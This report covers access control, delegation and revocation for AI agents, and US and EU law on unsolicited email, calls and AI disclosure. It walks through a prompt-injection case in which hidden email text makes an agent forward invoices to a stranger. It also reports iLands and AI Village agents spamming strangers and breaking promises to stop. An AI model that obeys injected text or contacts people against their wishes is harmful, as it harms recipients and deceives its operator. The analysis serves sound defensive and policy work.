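In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a program that had permission to write to a company's billing file. A user who lacked that permission asked the program to save some output under the billing file's name, and the program overwrote the billing records. Hardy called it a *confused deputy*, meaning a program that uses its authority for someone who lacks it.

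AI agents are especially vulnerable to this because they process their operator's instructions and everyone else's text in much the same way. Suppose the designer's agent has a token to read and send email, and a reply from a supposed client contains hidden text telling the agent to forward the designer's last ten invoices to an unfamiliar address. If the agent does so, the request passes the email service's checks because it comes from the right agent, acting for the right person, within the permission granted.

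Kasselman and colleagues insist that the language model must never have access to credentials, because an attacker could trick it into revealing them. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't stop the invoice attack, because the attacker doesn't need to steal the token if the surrounding software uses it whenever the model outputs a request to send an email.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* makes a useful distinction between information that can influence a decision and information that can authorise one. A client's email may supply a deadline, but should not be able to authorise sending invoices to a stranger. ToolFence, one of the systems in this survey, checks where the sensitive details in a command came from. With a check like this, the designer could restrict invoices to addresses they had entered personally.

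That would stop the attack, but the email service can't see the check because it happens on the operator's side. The service can ask the designer to confirm unusual acts, such as sending ten attachments to a new address. It can also offer narrower permissions to limit the damage an agent can do when someone tricks it.

### Permissions broader than the task

Narrow permissions are hard to write in advance, because an agent works out many of its steps along the way. The permissions that services offer can also be too broad. GitHub's `repo` permission, for example, lets an app read and change all of a user's code repositories, including private ones. An agent that only needs to publish one sample would get far more access than it needs.

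Asking the user to approve every step is a poor alternative. In an example from *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a marketing analyst tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it will get the most clicks. The agent might send hundreds of commands within seconds, too many for the analyst to approve one by one. The paper recommends setting rules in advance and asking the user only when something looks risky. An existing standard called CIBA allows that question to be sent to the user's phone while the agent continues with other work.

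South and colleagues propose letting users write limits in ordinary language, which a language model would turn into exact rules for the user to check. In their example, an agent may read and change a project's folders but not open the financial ones. This works because a computer can list folders and block access to some of them. The model may still mistranslate an instruction, and the user may miss the mistake in a long set of rules.

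Services can't enforce some instructions through permissions. Suppose the designer writes, "Send no more than 20 emails a day, and don't post anything untrue about other firms." An email service could enforce the first part. The 400 emails would then take 20 days, so the designer might hear a complaint and stop the agent before it finished. A social media service can't enforce the second part with a token, because a token that allows posting allows both true and false posts. The service could only withhold permission to post or ask the designer to approve each post.

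### Agents that pass authority to other agents

An agent may give part of its work to another agent, which may do the same. The service that receives the final request then has to trace it back through each of them. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes a record of every step that shows who gave authority to whom, when, and for what.

Each step in a chain of grants can pass on only permissions held at the previous step, so *S*ₙ₊₁ ⊆ *S*ₙ, where *S*ₙ is the set of permissions after step *n*. Suppose the designer lets the agent read samples, publish them and send email. The agent hires a writing agent and lets it only read samples. If the writing agent then hires a translation agent, it can pass on at most the permission to read samples. The service must also check that it trusts the issuer of each grant, that the dates are in order, and that each grant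 after the first was issued by the recipient of the previous one.

However, the full record is optional in Nagabhushanaradhya's proposal. The required field identifies only whoever delegated authority most recently, which for the translation agent is the writing agent. A service that receives only the required details may therefore never learn about the designer.

The rule also controls only permissions, so it would not stop the translation agent from copying the samples and sending them elsewhere through its own email account.

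### Slow revocation

Suppose the designer cancels the agent's permission at 9:10, and the agent has an email token that lasts until 10:00. If the email service checks only the signature and the expiry time, the token will work for another 50 minutes. An agent that sends a message every ten seconds could send 300 more. With five-minute tokens, it could send at most about 30. But the agent would then need a new token 12 times an hour, and it would stop working whenever the login server failed.

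Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key immediately. If someone steals a provider's key, the provider can remove the public key from its website, but services will keep accepting signatures from the stolen key until they refresh their saved copies. In Meunier and Major's example, a service may keep its copy for a day.

Authority is harder to check when one agent passes it to another. In some systems, an agent can create a narrower token for another agent without contacting the login server. This is fast, but the server may have no record of the new token, so *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls revocation "largely unsolved". Login providers can send cancellation notices through a protocol called the Shared Signals Framework, but this helps only if services are set up to receive them. A simpler safeguard is to limit how many times an agent can use a token, so that an agent with a token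 for 20 emails can't send 300, even if the cancellation arrives late.

A designer may also withdraw approval after an agent has queued a message, so the software needs to check the permission again just before sending the message.

### First sign-up

The code host could issue a token for the designer's agent because it already knew the designer. When an agent opens a new account, the service has no existing customer to ask whether the agent is authorized.

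Letting software register itself doesn't show that it acts with its operator's authority. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, has relied on a system that lets any program register with a server and receive credentials. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* warns that this creates large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to a responsible person or company. A program can instead publish a description of itself at a web address for the server to look up, but this proves little more than control of a web page.

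Someone the service already trusts therefore has to vouch for the operator, as Stripe does for people whose agents open Cloudflare accounts. A protocol called KYAPay puts verified identity details and payment information into one token, so that an agent can register with a new service and pay it in a single step. South and colleagues also suggest *personhood credentials*, which show that a real person is behind an account without necessarily revealing who it is. These could let a social network admit agents without also admitting thousands of fake users.

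Melcher and colleagues recommend that an agent pause for its designer's approval before it accepts terms. That pause could help here too if the approval also sent the code host proof that a person had agreed to the account. But this proof wouldn't keep out spammers, who can approve accounts just as easily as the designer can.

### Who decides which agents to trust

Critics worry that a few large companies would decide which agents can use the web. Cloudflare and Google employees are writing the main proposal for signed requests. Cloudflare also sells protection against bots, and Google runs a major login system and makes its own agents. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* supports signed requests but says they could produce a "two-tiered web" in which sites admit approved agents and block anonymous ones. A student who builds an agent at home could be blocked without having done anything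 wrong.

People who design open standards reply that nobody needs permission to take part. Under Web Bot Auth, anyone with a web address can publish a key, and a service can verify it without a previous relationship. Each service sets its own policy. Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature is not evidence that the sender is a bot or is hiding something. Verifiable credentials spread control further, since a service can accept them from many issuers.

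An open signing standard is a good answer to the worry about who can sign, but it doesn't determine which agents a service will accept. Email has a similar problem: anyone can run a mail server and sign its messages, yet a new server may struggle to reach inboxes because a few large companies run most of the spam filters. A small shop won't investigate thousands of unfamiliar agents, so it will probably use a list from its security company. The company that maintains the list will then have much of the power that the open standard was meant to spread. Public registries might give the shop another source of information. The IETF draft *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), for example, describes a format in which agents publish their identity and purpose.

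Services can reduce this risk by asking for less information about who operates an agent. They rarely need to know this to show the agent a public web page, but they have a much better reason to ask when they let it email strangers.

### What the services could have learned about the designer

The designer's agent presented none of these credentials. If the provider had signed the agent's requests, the three services could have identified the provider and perhaps asked it about the account. A delegation token or credential could have led them to the designer and limited what the agent could do. None of these methods would have revealed that the post about the firm was false.

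| Method | Which software? | For which person? | What did they allow? | Did they mean this act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared password or session | Not shown | The account holder, who may not be the one acting | Not shown; the agent can do whatever the account can | Not shown |
| Signed request | The holder of the key, usually the provider | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| On-behalf-of token | The named agent and app | The account holder | The listed permissions | Only that the act is within those permissions |
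| AP2 payment mandate | Needs a separate check | The person who signed | A purchase on set conditions | Fairly clear if they approved the exact cart |
| Verifiable credential | The agent, if the credential describes it | A person for whom a trusted issuer vouches | Whatever delegation the credential contains | Only that the act is within that delegation |

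## When an agent may email, call or message a stranger

An operator can permit an agent to send email but cannot consent on the recipients' behalf. In the United States, a business may email strangers without prior consent, as long as it identifies itself honestly and lets them opt out. German law requires consent before the first message, even between businesses. American law is stricter about calls than about email, and generally requires consent before an AI voice is used to call a mobile or home phone.

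Legislators wrote these rules for senders who knew whom they were contacting, but on the platforms iLands and the AI Village, agents themselves picked the recipients.

### The iLands emails

iLands is an app on which people create agents that are supposed to earn money online. Its founder, Kaixin Tang, explained the funding in a post that the journalist Ernie Smith (2026) shared on 10 September. An agent runs on tokens, which here are iLands' own units and represent about $1 of computing per thousand. It starts with 3,000 to 10,000 of them and spends about 230 a day on average, so the starting balance lasts between 13 and 43 days. At zero the agent enters "Deep Rest", a pause from which it can recover. A $20 job would pay for roughly another 87 days.

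Tang counted more than 27,000 agents. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ-агенты вышли искать работу и первым делом сломали электронную почту* that the site showed over 70,000 active agents on 16 September, although the two figures may not measure the same thing. iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* gave 77,508 for 23 October.

Many of these agents looked for work by emailing journalists, lawyers, academics and company founders. Tangermann's *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (2026) reported on 15 September that the news site Futurism had received more than a dozen such emails in six weeks, so the first ones probably arrived in early August. One agent told Futurism that its shrinking token budget made looking for work "a survival mechanic". According to Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), Smith received over a dozen in three days, all from the iLands.app domain and typically asking about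 $25 for research. An agent calling itself Valdris asked a games publication to announce its five-page Dungeons & Dragons adventure (Codega, *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module*, 2026).

Jeff Sebo, a New York University philosopher who studies AI consciousness, told Koebler that he had received about 40 emails in a week. Nearly all began by mentioning his research. Some contained only questions, but most were requests for a donation or paid work.

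Tang apologised to Sebo and said that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails". That may be true, but the company had built a system in which agents need income, and it had given them email addresses. Its website also presents cold emails to two philosophers, Henry Shevlin and Toby Ord, as success stories, and mentions a "First Paycheck" programme for agents that earn money from outside.

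By mid-September iLands had added a link that lets a recipient unsubscribe from one agent or from all of them. Tang said the company was still reviewing limits on how often agents write, a check to stop several agents writing to the same person, and controls to end contact. Koebler was still receiving several emails a day in December, according to *Viral AI Agents Obsessed With Explaining How Bad They Are at Making Money* (2026). This suggests that the other measures have done little for people who don't use the link. It isn't evidence that the link fails, because Koebler had deliberately not unsubscribed.

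No regulator or court appears to have taken public action against iLands as of early December 2026. Spam filters may have had more effect, since some of the agents' recent emails include complaints that filters block them.

### The AI Village emails

The AI Village is an experiment run by Sage, a nonprofit, in which several AI agents have computers, a group chat and a shared goal. In December 2025 the goal was to "do random acts of kindness". On Christmas Day an agent emailed the well-known programmer Rob Pike to thank him for his contributions to computing, and Pike was furious. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger who reconstructed the incident, found that the agent had taken Pike's address from the public record of a code change on GitHub.

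According to emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam*, nobody had told the agents in the Village to use email. They had a Google Workspace account and chose email as a way to be kind. Under an earlier goal, Village agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most contained errors, and most went to addresses the agents had made up.

After Pike complained, Sage changed the agents' instructions to prohibit unsolicited email. This is a weaker safeguard than taking away the mailbox, because a model can misread an instruction or decide that an email is welcome.

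### What American law requires of an email

The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 covers *commercial* email, which means email whose primary purpose is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service. It applies to a single email as well as to a mass mailing, and has no exception for emails to businesses. The Act does not require consent, but it sets these conditions:

1. The header, which includes the "from" line and the sending address, must not mislead.
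2. The subject line must not mislead the recipient about the contents.
3. The email must make clear that it is an advertisement, unless the recipient agreed to receive it.
4. It must include a valid postal address, which can be a post office box.
5. It must explain how to opt out. The opt-out method must work for at least 30 days, and the sender must stop within ten business days of a request.

Under the Act's header rule, a technically accurate header is still misleading if the sender obtained the email address through false pretences. An agent that ticks "I am a human" to get a mailbox may therefore break this rule with every advertisement it sends from that mailbox.

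The FTC can seek up to $53,088 for each unlawful email, a figure it set in January 2025. To get penalties, it must show that the defendant knew, or should have known, that the conduct was illegal. Courts also consider how culpable the defendant was and how much they can pay. In 2024 the security-camera company Verkada agreed to pay $2.95 million in a case over more than 30 million emails, or about ten cents per email.

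State attorneys general and email providers can also sue under federal law, but ordinary recipients cannot. California lets recipients claim up to $1,000 an email if the header is false or the subject line misleads. Federal law overrides most state rules on commercial email but allows those against deception. In *Balsam v. Trancos* (2012), a California appeals court held that a header was false because the sender's domain names did not identify the company and could not be traced to it through a public register. An agent that invents a business name therefore runs a serious risk of liability in California.

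### Who sends an email that nobody ordered

Under CAN-SPAM, a person *initiates* an email by originating or transmitting it, or by paying or inducing someone else to do so on their behalf. The *sender* is an initiator whose product, service or website the email promotes. One email can have several initiators. In *Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit held that Power, its users and Facebook had all initiated promotional messages on Facebook, since each had done something to bring them about. Facebook lost its CAN-SPAM claim because the messages did not mislead anyone.

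The designer is fairly clearly both initiator and sender, because the designer started the software that sent the emails and the emails promote the designer's services. The provider's position is less certain. The Act exempts *routine conveyance*, in which a company's equipment automatically passes on an email to recipients "another person" chose. Gmail can rely on this exemption when a customer types in an address.

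iLands would have more trouble. If Tang is right that no human organised the emails, then no other person chose the recipients, and the exemption does not seem to fit. The company could answer that each agent is its operator's tool, so the law should treat the operator as having chosen. Koebler's December report weakens that answer somewhat. After Koebler asked iLands for comment, Tang brought back online some users' agents that had run out of money, which suggests that the company keeps a good deal of control. No court has yet applied the exemption to an agent that picks its own recipients.

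Smith wrote that the iLands approach breaks CAN-SPAM. He is probably right about the sales emails sent before the unsubscribe link appeared. The software company DB Pro published one of these emails, which offered a research brief for $20 and promised "no follow-up spam". The email is an advertisement, so CAN-SPAM requires it to include a way to opt out, and a promise not to write again doesn't meet that requirement.

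### Countries that require consent first

The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires a business to get a person's consent before sending them marketing by email or using an automated calling system. A business may email existing customers about similar products without that consent if it lets them refuse. The directive also bans marketing email that disguises the sender or gives no valid address for asking the sender to stop.

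The consent rule protects individuals, and each country decides how far to protect companies. Britain, which kept its version of the rules after leaving the EU, generally lets a business send marketing email to a company without consent. Germany requires express consent for marketing email to companies as well. In 2009 its Federal Court of Justice held that even one unsolicited advertising email can unlawfully interfere with a business, because the recipient has to spend time sorting it from wanted mail.

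German recipients usually enforce the rule themselves. A business's lawyer warns the sender by letter and asks them to pay the legal costs and sign a promise to stop, with a penalty for each breach. Competitors and some associations can also act. Damages are harder to get. In January 2025 the same court refused to award a man €500 over a single advertising email because he had not shown that it harmed him.

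Canada's anti-spam law also requires consent, but consent can be implied if a person has published a business address without saying that they don't want unsolicited messages, and the message is relevant to their work. An agent that reads a company's website before writing could meet this test more easily than a sender of mass mailings. The message must still identify the sender and include a working unsubscribe option. The maximum penalty is CA$1 million for an individual and CA$10 million for a company. Pizza Hut Canada paid CA$500,000 to settle a case in 2026, according to Alaa's *Largest Email Marketing Fines on Record*, published on a trade site.

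### Collecting the addresses

In Europe, separate rules apply when an agent looks for an address to write to. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an address like anna.schmidt@firm.example is personal data, even if it is on the firm's public website. A shared address such as info@firm.example is usually not personal data.

Whoever decides why and how to use the data needs a legal ground, which for marketing is normally consent or a "legitimate interest". They must also identify themselves to the person and say where they found the address, no later than in the first message. If the person objects to marketing, the marketing must stop. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

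In Germany, contacting people in breach of advertising law can also make the use of their contact details unlawful under data protection law. A company took dentists' contact details from public directories and phoned them to ask whether they had precious metals to sell. In January 2025 the Federal Administrative Court held that the company had no legitimate interest in using the details this way, because the calls broke advertising law. The same reasoning would apply to an agent that collects German addresses for emails it has no right to send.

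The GDPR can apply to a business outside the EU that offers goods or services to people there. The Californian designer could argue that the offer goes to companies, not people. That argument is weaker when the recipient is a one-person business or a named employee.

American law is much looser. California's privacy statute covers only larger businesses and companies that handle a lot of personal data, and it excludes most information that people have made public. However, CAN-SPAM makes it an aggravating factor to use software to collect addresses from a website with a notice that it will not share them, or to register multiple accounts for sending unlawful email. In either case, a state attorney general can ask for triple damages. An agent that reads thousands of websites could easily miss a notice about sharing addresses.

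### Calls and texts

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 prohibits calls to mobile phones that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the prior express consent of the person called. A similar ban covers calls to home phones, with more exceptions. The person called can sue for $500 a call, which a court can triple if the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully.

In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as artificial under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. A few weeks earlier, voters in New Hampshire had received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them not to vote in the state's primary. The FCC later fined the consultant behind those calls $6 million under a separate law, which covers faked caller ID. In August 2024 the FCC proposed further rules for AI calls, including a requirement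 that callers disclose their use of AI.

Courts have since reduced the FCC's influence over the Act. In January 2025 an appeals court struck down a rule that would have required consumers to consent to each seller separately. That June, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, the Supreme Court held that trial judges do not have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that spoken consent is enough for a telemarketing call with a recorded voice, though the FCC's rules require written consent.

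A defendant could now ask a judge to ignore the 2024 ruling on AI voices. This would probably fail, because a software-generated voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. The recipient's consent would be a better defence, but publishing a phone number on a website is not consent to sales calls from a machine.

People are less protected from texts because texts have no voice. The Act also restricts automatic dialling systems, but in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) the Supreme Court limited that term to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. An agent that looks up a plumber's number and texts it doesn't use such a generator. The national do-not-call list may still protect the plumber if the number counts as residential, though trial courts disagree about whether a text is a "call" for that purpose.

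### Messages on social media

X's terms forbid an automated account from sending direct messages to people who have not invited them. General laws can also apply, and breaking them can bring penalties beyond the account closure that a service can impose.

In Europe, the ePrivacy Directive's definition of electronic mail covers direct messages that are stored on a server until the recipient opens them. National spam rules can reach further. An Aarhus court fined a Danish retailer, Secondfootballshirts, DKK 100,000 after its giveaways asked people to tag their friends, which produced 10,750 unsolicited notifications (Touil (2026), in *Danish Court Fines Tag-a-Friend Giveaways Under Spam Ban*). The fine was about DKK 9 per notification. The retailer had only encouraged other people to do the tagging, which suggests that agent platforms could be liable for messages they prompt others to send.

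In the United States, federal trial courts in California have applied CAN-SPAM to messages inside MySpace and Facebook, reading "electronic mail" to cover a social network's own inbox. This lets the network sue the sender. MySpace won a judgment of about $230 million against two spammers in 2008, though such judgments are hard to collect. These cases involved huge volumes of messages, so they offer little guidance on an agent that writes to six people. It is also unclear how far the Act covers public replies and tags.

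### The designer's emails and calls

Suppose the designer's agent signs its 400 emails with the invented studio name, offers design work, and includes neither a postal address nor a way to opt out. All 400 break CAN-SPAM, including the 40 to Germany, because the Act covers email sent from American computers as well as email sent to them. Suppose also that seven of the ten calls reach mobile phones in the United States and three reach office landlines, and that nobody consented.

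| Contact | What makes it unlawful | Largest penalty or damages |
|---|---|---|
| 360 emails to US businesses | No postal address or opt-out; possibly a false header | $19.1 million in FTC penalties; $360,000 to recipients under California law if the header is false |
| 40 emails to German businesses | The same faults, and no prior consent | $2.1 million in FTC penalties; German court orders and legal costs |
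| 7 calls to mobile phones | Artificial voice without consent | $3,500, or $10,500 if knowing or wilful |
| 3 calls to office landlines | Caller did not give a registered business name | FCC penalties, but probably no damages for the people called |

The designer is very unlikely to pay penalties as large as the FTC figures. At the rate Verkada paid, the penalty for the 400 emails would be about $40, and the FTC rarely pursues anyone this small. The designer could also deny knowing what the agent was sending, but that claim is weak if they told the software to find clients and never checked its emails.

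The California claim is more realistic, because any recipient can bring it and the designer is in California. A court can reduce the damages to $100 an email if the designer set up reasonable safeguards and followed them, but an operator who approves none of an agent's steps will find that hard to show.

In Germany, if five of the 40 businesses hired lawyers at €400 each, the designer would face €2,000 in costs. Collecting that money in California would cost the businesses more than they would recover. The greater risk is that the designer signs a promise to stop, but nobody tells the agent and it emails one of the businesses again.

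Recording the calls could also be expensive. Voice agents often keep a recording, and California requires everyone's consent to record a call that involves a mobile phone. The state allows damages of $5,000 per violation, so seven calls to Californians recorded without that consent could cost $35,000, ten times the basic damages under the federal statute.

The 360 American emails would have been lawful without anyone's consent if each had included the designer's real name, a post office box, a working opt-out and a line saying that the email was an advertisement. The same changes would not have made the 40 German emails or the seven calls lawful.

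### Messages that sell nothing

CAN-SPAM did not apply to the thank-you email to Pike because it was not commercial. The email industry defines spam more broadly. The emailexpert writer says email sent without a human decision to send it is "almost certainly spam", and Kgomo notes that the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus considers whether the recipient consented and whether the email was sent in bulk, regardless of its content.

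The philosopher Henry Shevlin received an email from an agent that wanted to discuss his recent paper and said it was not trying to convince him of anything. After he posted about it, more agents wrote to him with questions, Fast Company reports. An email in which an agent asks for a donation to pay for its own tokens is harder to classify as commercial or noncommercial, because it offers nothing for sale but the money ends up with a company. Under CAN-SPAM, mentioning a business does not by itself make an email commercial, so a line at the bottom identifying iLands as the source is not enough to make it commercial.

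Congress had a good reason to limit the law to advertising. American courts protect political, religious and personal speech more strongly than commercial speech. In 2008 Virginia's highest court struck down a state spam law because it also covered anonymous bulk email about politics and religion. A law against all unsolicited email from agents would face the same objection if it stopped a tenant from using an agent to write to every member of the city council.

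In the United States, a recipient has few legal ways to stop friendly emails. Intel's trespass claim failed in *Intel v. Hamidi* because the emails did not harm its computers. In Europe, the GDPR can require the operator to justify using a person's address, even if the message isn't marketing.

### Many agents that each send a few

Volume limits usually apply to one account or one domain. Nylas, for example, lets a company cap how many emails each agent account sends in a day. This helps when a program gets stuck in a loop. But if iLands' 77,508 agents each sent five emails a day, together they would send more than 387,000.

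Gmail applies stricter rules to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. For example, their marketing messages must let people unsubscribe in one click. Gmail counts all messages from a domain together, so agents that share iLands.app can't avoid these rules by sending a few each.

Agents that use their operators' own accounts are harder to catch. *Laying it on thick* (Sloan, 2026) describes a sharp increase in emails that seem to come from people telling an AI to find 500 writers or YouTubers and send each a customised message from the user's account. The account may be years old and stay below the provider's limits, and no two emails have the same text for a filter to match.

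Each email counts separately under the law, so spreading unlawful emails over many senders does not make them legal, but it does make enforcement impractical. A regulator can justify a case against one company that sent 400,000 unlawful emails much more easily than cases against 1,000 freelancers who sent 400 each. Even the federal crime of sending spam through falsely registered accounts generally requires at least five such accounts, and the designer's agent opened only three. It also generally requires more than 100 emails in a day, or larger totals over a month or year.

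### Opt-outs that the next agent ignores

Under CAN-SPAM, an opt-out binds the sender, meaning the person whose product or service the email promotes. If the designer runs three agents, a business that opts out with one has opted out with all three, even if the agents don't share a memory. If 40 agents advertise the services of 40 different operators, there may be 40 senders, and a recipient like Sebo might have to opt out 40 times unless a court treats the platform as the sender.

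iLands gives recipients a link to stop all emails, which is more than the Act would require on that reading. Promises from individual agents are less reliable. Antipov reports that some iLands agents said they would not write again without a reply, then repeated their offers. An agent may lose that promise when its working memory fills up, or may never treat "please don't" in a reply as an opt-out. A dependable system would save every refusal in a shared list and have ordinary code check that list just before sending each email, rather than rely on the model's memory.

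The ten-business-day limit is also longer than necessary for software. It dates from a time when companies passed mailing lists from one contractor to another, but a program can update a list in seconds. An agent that sends 20 emails a day could send 200 more in ten working days.

Phone rules have a similar gap. The FCC adopted a rule that would make one request to stop apply to all of a company's automated calls and texts that need consent. It has repeatedly postponed the rule after businesses said their departments keep separate records.

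A shared list works only on the platform that keeps it. In 2003 Congress asked the FTC to plan a national do-not-email register, like the one for phone calls. The FTC advised against it the next year, because spammers could use the register as a list of working addresses and nobody could reliably tell who had sent an email. Mail servers now authenticate senders' domains much better, and a register could store scrambled versions of addresses for senders to check against. But the FTC's first objection still applies, because a dishonest sender could test guessed addresses against the register.

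## When an agent must say that it is an AI and for whom it acts

No general law in the United States requires an agent to tell strangers that it is an AI. California's bot law covers only deception meant to produce a sale or influence a vote. Most other state laws protect consumers, so they don't help a business that receives a sales pitch from an agent. The EU has had a broader rule since 2 August 2026, but it binds the company that builds the agent, not the person who sets it running.

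### California's bot law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), usually called SB 1001, has been in force since July 2019. It makes it unlawful to use a bot to communicate with someone in California online if the person using the bot:

1. intends to mislead the other person about the bot's artificial identity;
2. does this to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication; and
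3. wants to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote.

A *bot* is an automated online account for which "all or substantially all of the actions or posts" are not the result of a person. The designer approved none of the agent's steps, so the social media account fits this definition. Starting the agent shouldn't make everything it did the result of a person, because someone starts every bot and the law would then cover none of them. It is less clear whether an account shared by a person and a program is a bot. *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure* (2019), by the lawyer Richard Schwartz, gives the example of a customer-service account, which might not be a bot if an employee takes over after a few automated questions.

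Deception is harder to establish. Suppose a designer's agent calls itself Sam, hides that it is software and offers a logo for $300. If the customer gets that logo at that price, the agent has arguably deceived them about who was writing but not about the offer. The case is stronger if "Sam" claims 15 years of experience, because that is a lie about what the customer is buying. Liability also depends on what the designer intended. A designer who never told the agent to pose as a human, and didn't know that it was doing so, has a good defence.

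Anyone who discloses that their bot is a bot avoids liability under SB 1001. The disclosure must be clear and conspicuous, but it doesn't have to name the operator. Schwartz thinks a label in the account's name or bio would probably be enough. The operator of a labelled bot can still be liable under other laws for fraud or illegal spam.

SB 1001 sets no penalty of its own and doesn't give deceived people a right to sue. In *Siri* (2018), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected the state's attorney general to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A legislative committee estimated that enforcement would cost the state tens of thousands of dollars. Schwartz took this to mean less than one full-time lawyer a year.

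### Small websites and private email

SB 1001's ban on deceptive bots applies to a bot on a small forum as well as to one on X. Schwartz also writes that the law covers only bots on social media platforms with at least 10 million users, but the text doesn't support this. The threshold of 10 million monthly US visitors is part of the definition of "online platform", a term used only in the provision that the law imposes no duty on companies that provide services to such platforms. The ban uses the word "online", which has a separate definition with no minimum size.

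The threshold seems to be left over from an earlier draft. In March 2018 the bill would have required online platforms to let users report bots, to respond to those reports and to send regular figures to the attorney general, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018). Legislators removed those duties but kept the definition. The result still confuses people. In 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* summarised "existing law" with a definition of a bot that isn't in the statute.

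Whether the law covers private email is less certain. The statute defines "online" as appearing on a website or app that is "public-facing", and it doesn't mention email. A prosecutor could argue that Gmail is public-facing because anyone can open an account there. The designer would reply that an email appears only in one person's inbox, which the public cannot see. The designer's reading is somewhat better, because the definition gives "a social network or publication" as examples. The law is more likely to cover a direct message on X, since X is a social network even when the message is private. An ordinary phone call isn't online, so the law doesn't cover it.

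### What AB 410 would have changed

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have removed most of these limits. Prosecutors would not have needed to prove intent to deceive or a connection to a sale or an election. Anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to make sure the bot disclosed that it was one when it first contacted a person, answered truthfully if asked, and didn't try to mislead anyone about what it was.

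The bill covered accounts and applications that a reasonable person could mistake for a human. Its main requirement did not include the word "online", so it would probably have applied to private email. The attorney general and local prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation. The maximum penalty for sending 100 of the designer's emails to Californians without a disclosure would have been $100,000. But even this bill would not have required the agent to name its operator.

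The Assembly passed AB 410, but a Senate committee held it on 29 August 2025 and it went no further.

### Other states and federal preemption

Utah requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to say so if the customer clearly asks whether they are dealing with a human. People in licensed occupations, such as doctors, must disclose it without being asked in certain high-risk conversations. The maximum administrative fine is $2,500 per violation. An honest business can easily follow the rule about answering customers, but the rule does little for customers who don't think to ask.

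Under Maine's law, in force since September 2025, a business may not use a chatbot or similar technology in a way that could lead a reasonable consumer to believe they are dealing with a human, unless it clearly tells them otherwise. This applies whether or not the consumer asks. The law is broader than SB 1001 because the state doesn't have to prove an intent to deceive, but it still protects only consumers.

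New York's main disclosure law covers *AI companions*, programs that simulate a continuing human relationship. Since November 2025, their operators have had to remind users at the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours after that, that they are not talking to a human. An agent that sends one sales email is not a companion, so this law does not apply to it. Another state law requires advertisers to disclose computer-generated performers who look like real people, but it exempts audio advertisements, so it would not cover the designer's calls.

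Colorado's 2024 AI Act included a general duty to tell consumers that they were interacting with an AI, unless this was obvious. Legislators postponed the Act, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new law is narrower, covers automated decisions, and starts in January 2027.

California has an older rule for phone calls made with automatic dialling-and-announcing devices. According to the Assembly committee's summary, a person speaking in a natural human voice must first give the caller's business name, ask whether the recipient agrees to hear a recorded message, and say so if that message uses an artificial voice. An agent that makes calls without a human on the line can't comply, because it has no natural human voice. Its operator would argue that the rule covers recorded messages, whereas the agent generates its speech during the call.

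The federal government may override some of these laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told federal agencies to look for ways to displace them. EPIC, a privacy group, has contested each of these moves and argues that no president or agency can erase a state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 29 November 2026). Congress can override state laws by statute, and a draft bill would block state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). SB 1001 might survive such a bill, because it regulates how people use bots rather than how companies develop them.

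### The EU's rule for providers

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. It has applied since 2 August 2026, including to products already on the market. It does not apply to professional users like the designer.

The Act leaves many questions open, including how the duty works for agents. The European Commission (2026) approved guidelines on 20 July but left formal adoption until November, when the translations were ready. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the law firm William Fry, in *Part 1* (2026), expects national authorities to follow them closely and to need a reason to depart from them.

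The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define an interaction as a two-way exchange. The AI may start it, and a single message and reply is enough. The rule therefore covers an agent that emails a stranger and can read the answer. It doesn't cover an ordinary out-of-office reply, because that isn't AI.

The interaction must also be direct for the disclosure duty to apply. If the designer asks a chatbot for a draft, reviews it properly and sends it personally, the recipient is dealing with the designer, so Article 50(1) doesn't require anyone to disclose the chatbot. If the agent sends the email itself, the designer's ability to step in doesn't remove the duty.

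Providers can use any clear disclosure method that is easy to distinguish from the surrounding material, as long as the person receives the disclosure by the first interaction. The Commission's examples are a label at the top of an agent's email and a spoken statement at the start of a call. One notice is usually enough, but agents need to repeat it in riskier situations, such as giving financial advice or talking with children, and whenever someone asks or seems confused about what they are dealing with.

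The Commission considers several common practices insufficient on their own:

- a notice that appears only in the terms and conditions or behind a link;
- a hidden watermark that only software can detect;
- a vague word such as "assistant";
- a general statement that a website's services use AI;
- a technical statement such as "this system uses LLMs";
- a distinctive tone at the start of a phone call.

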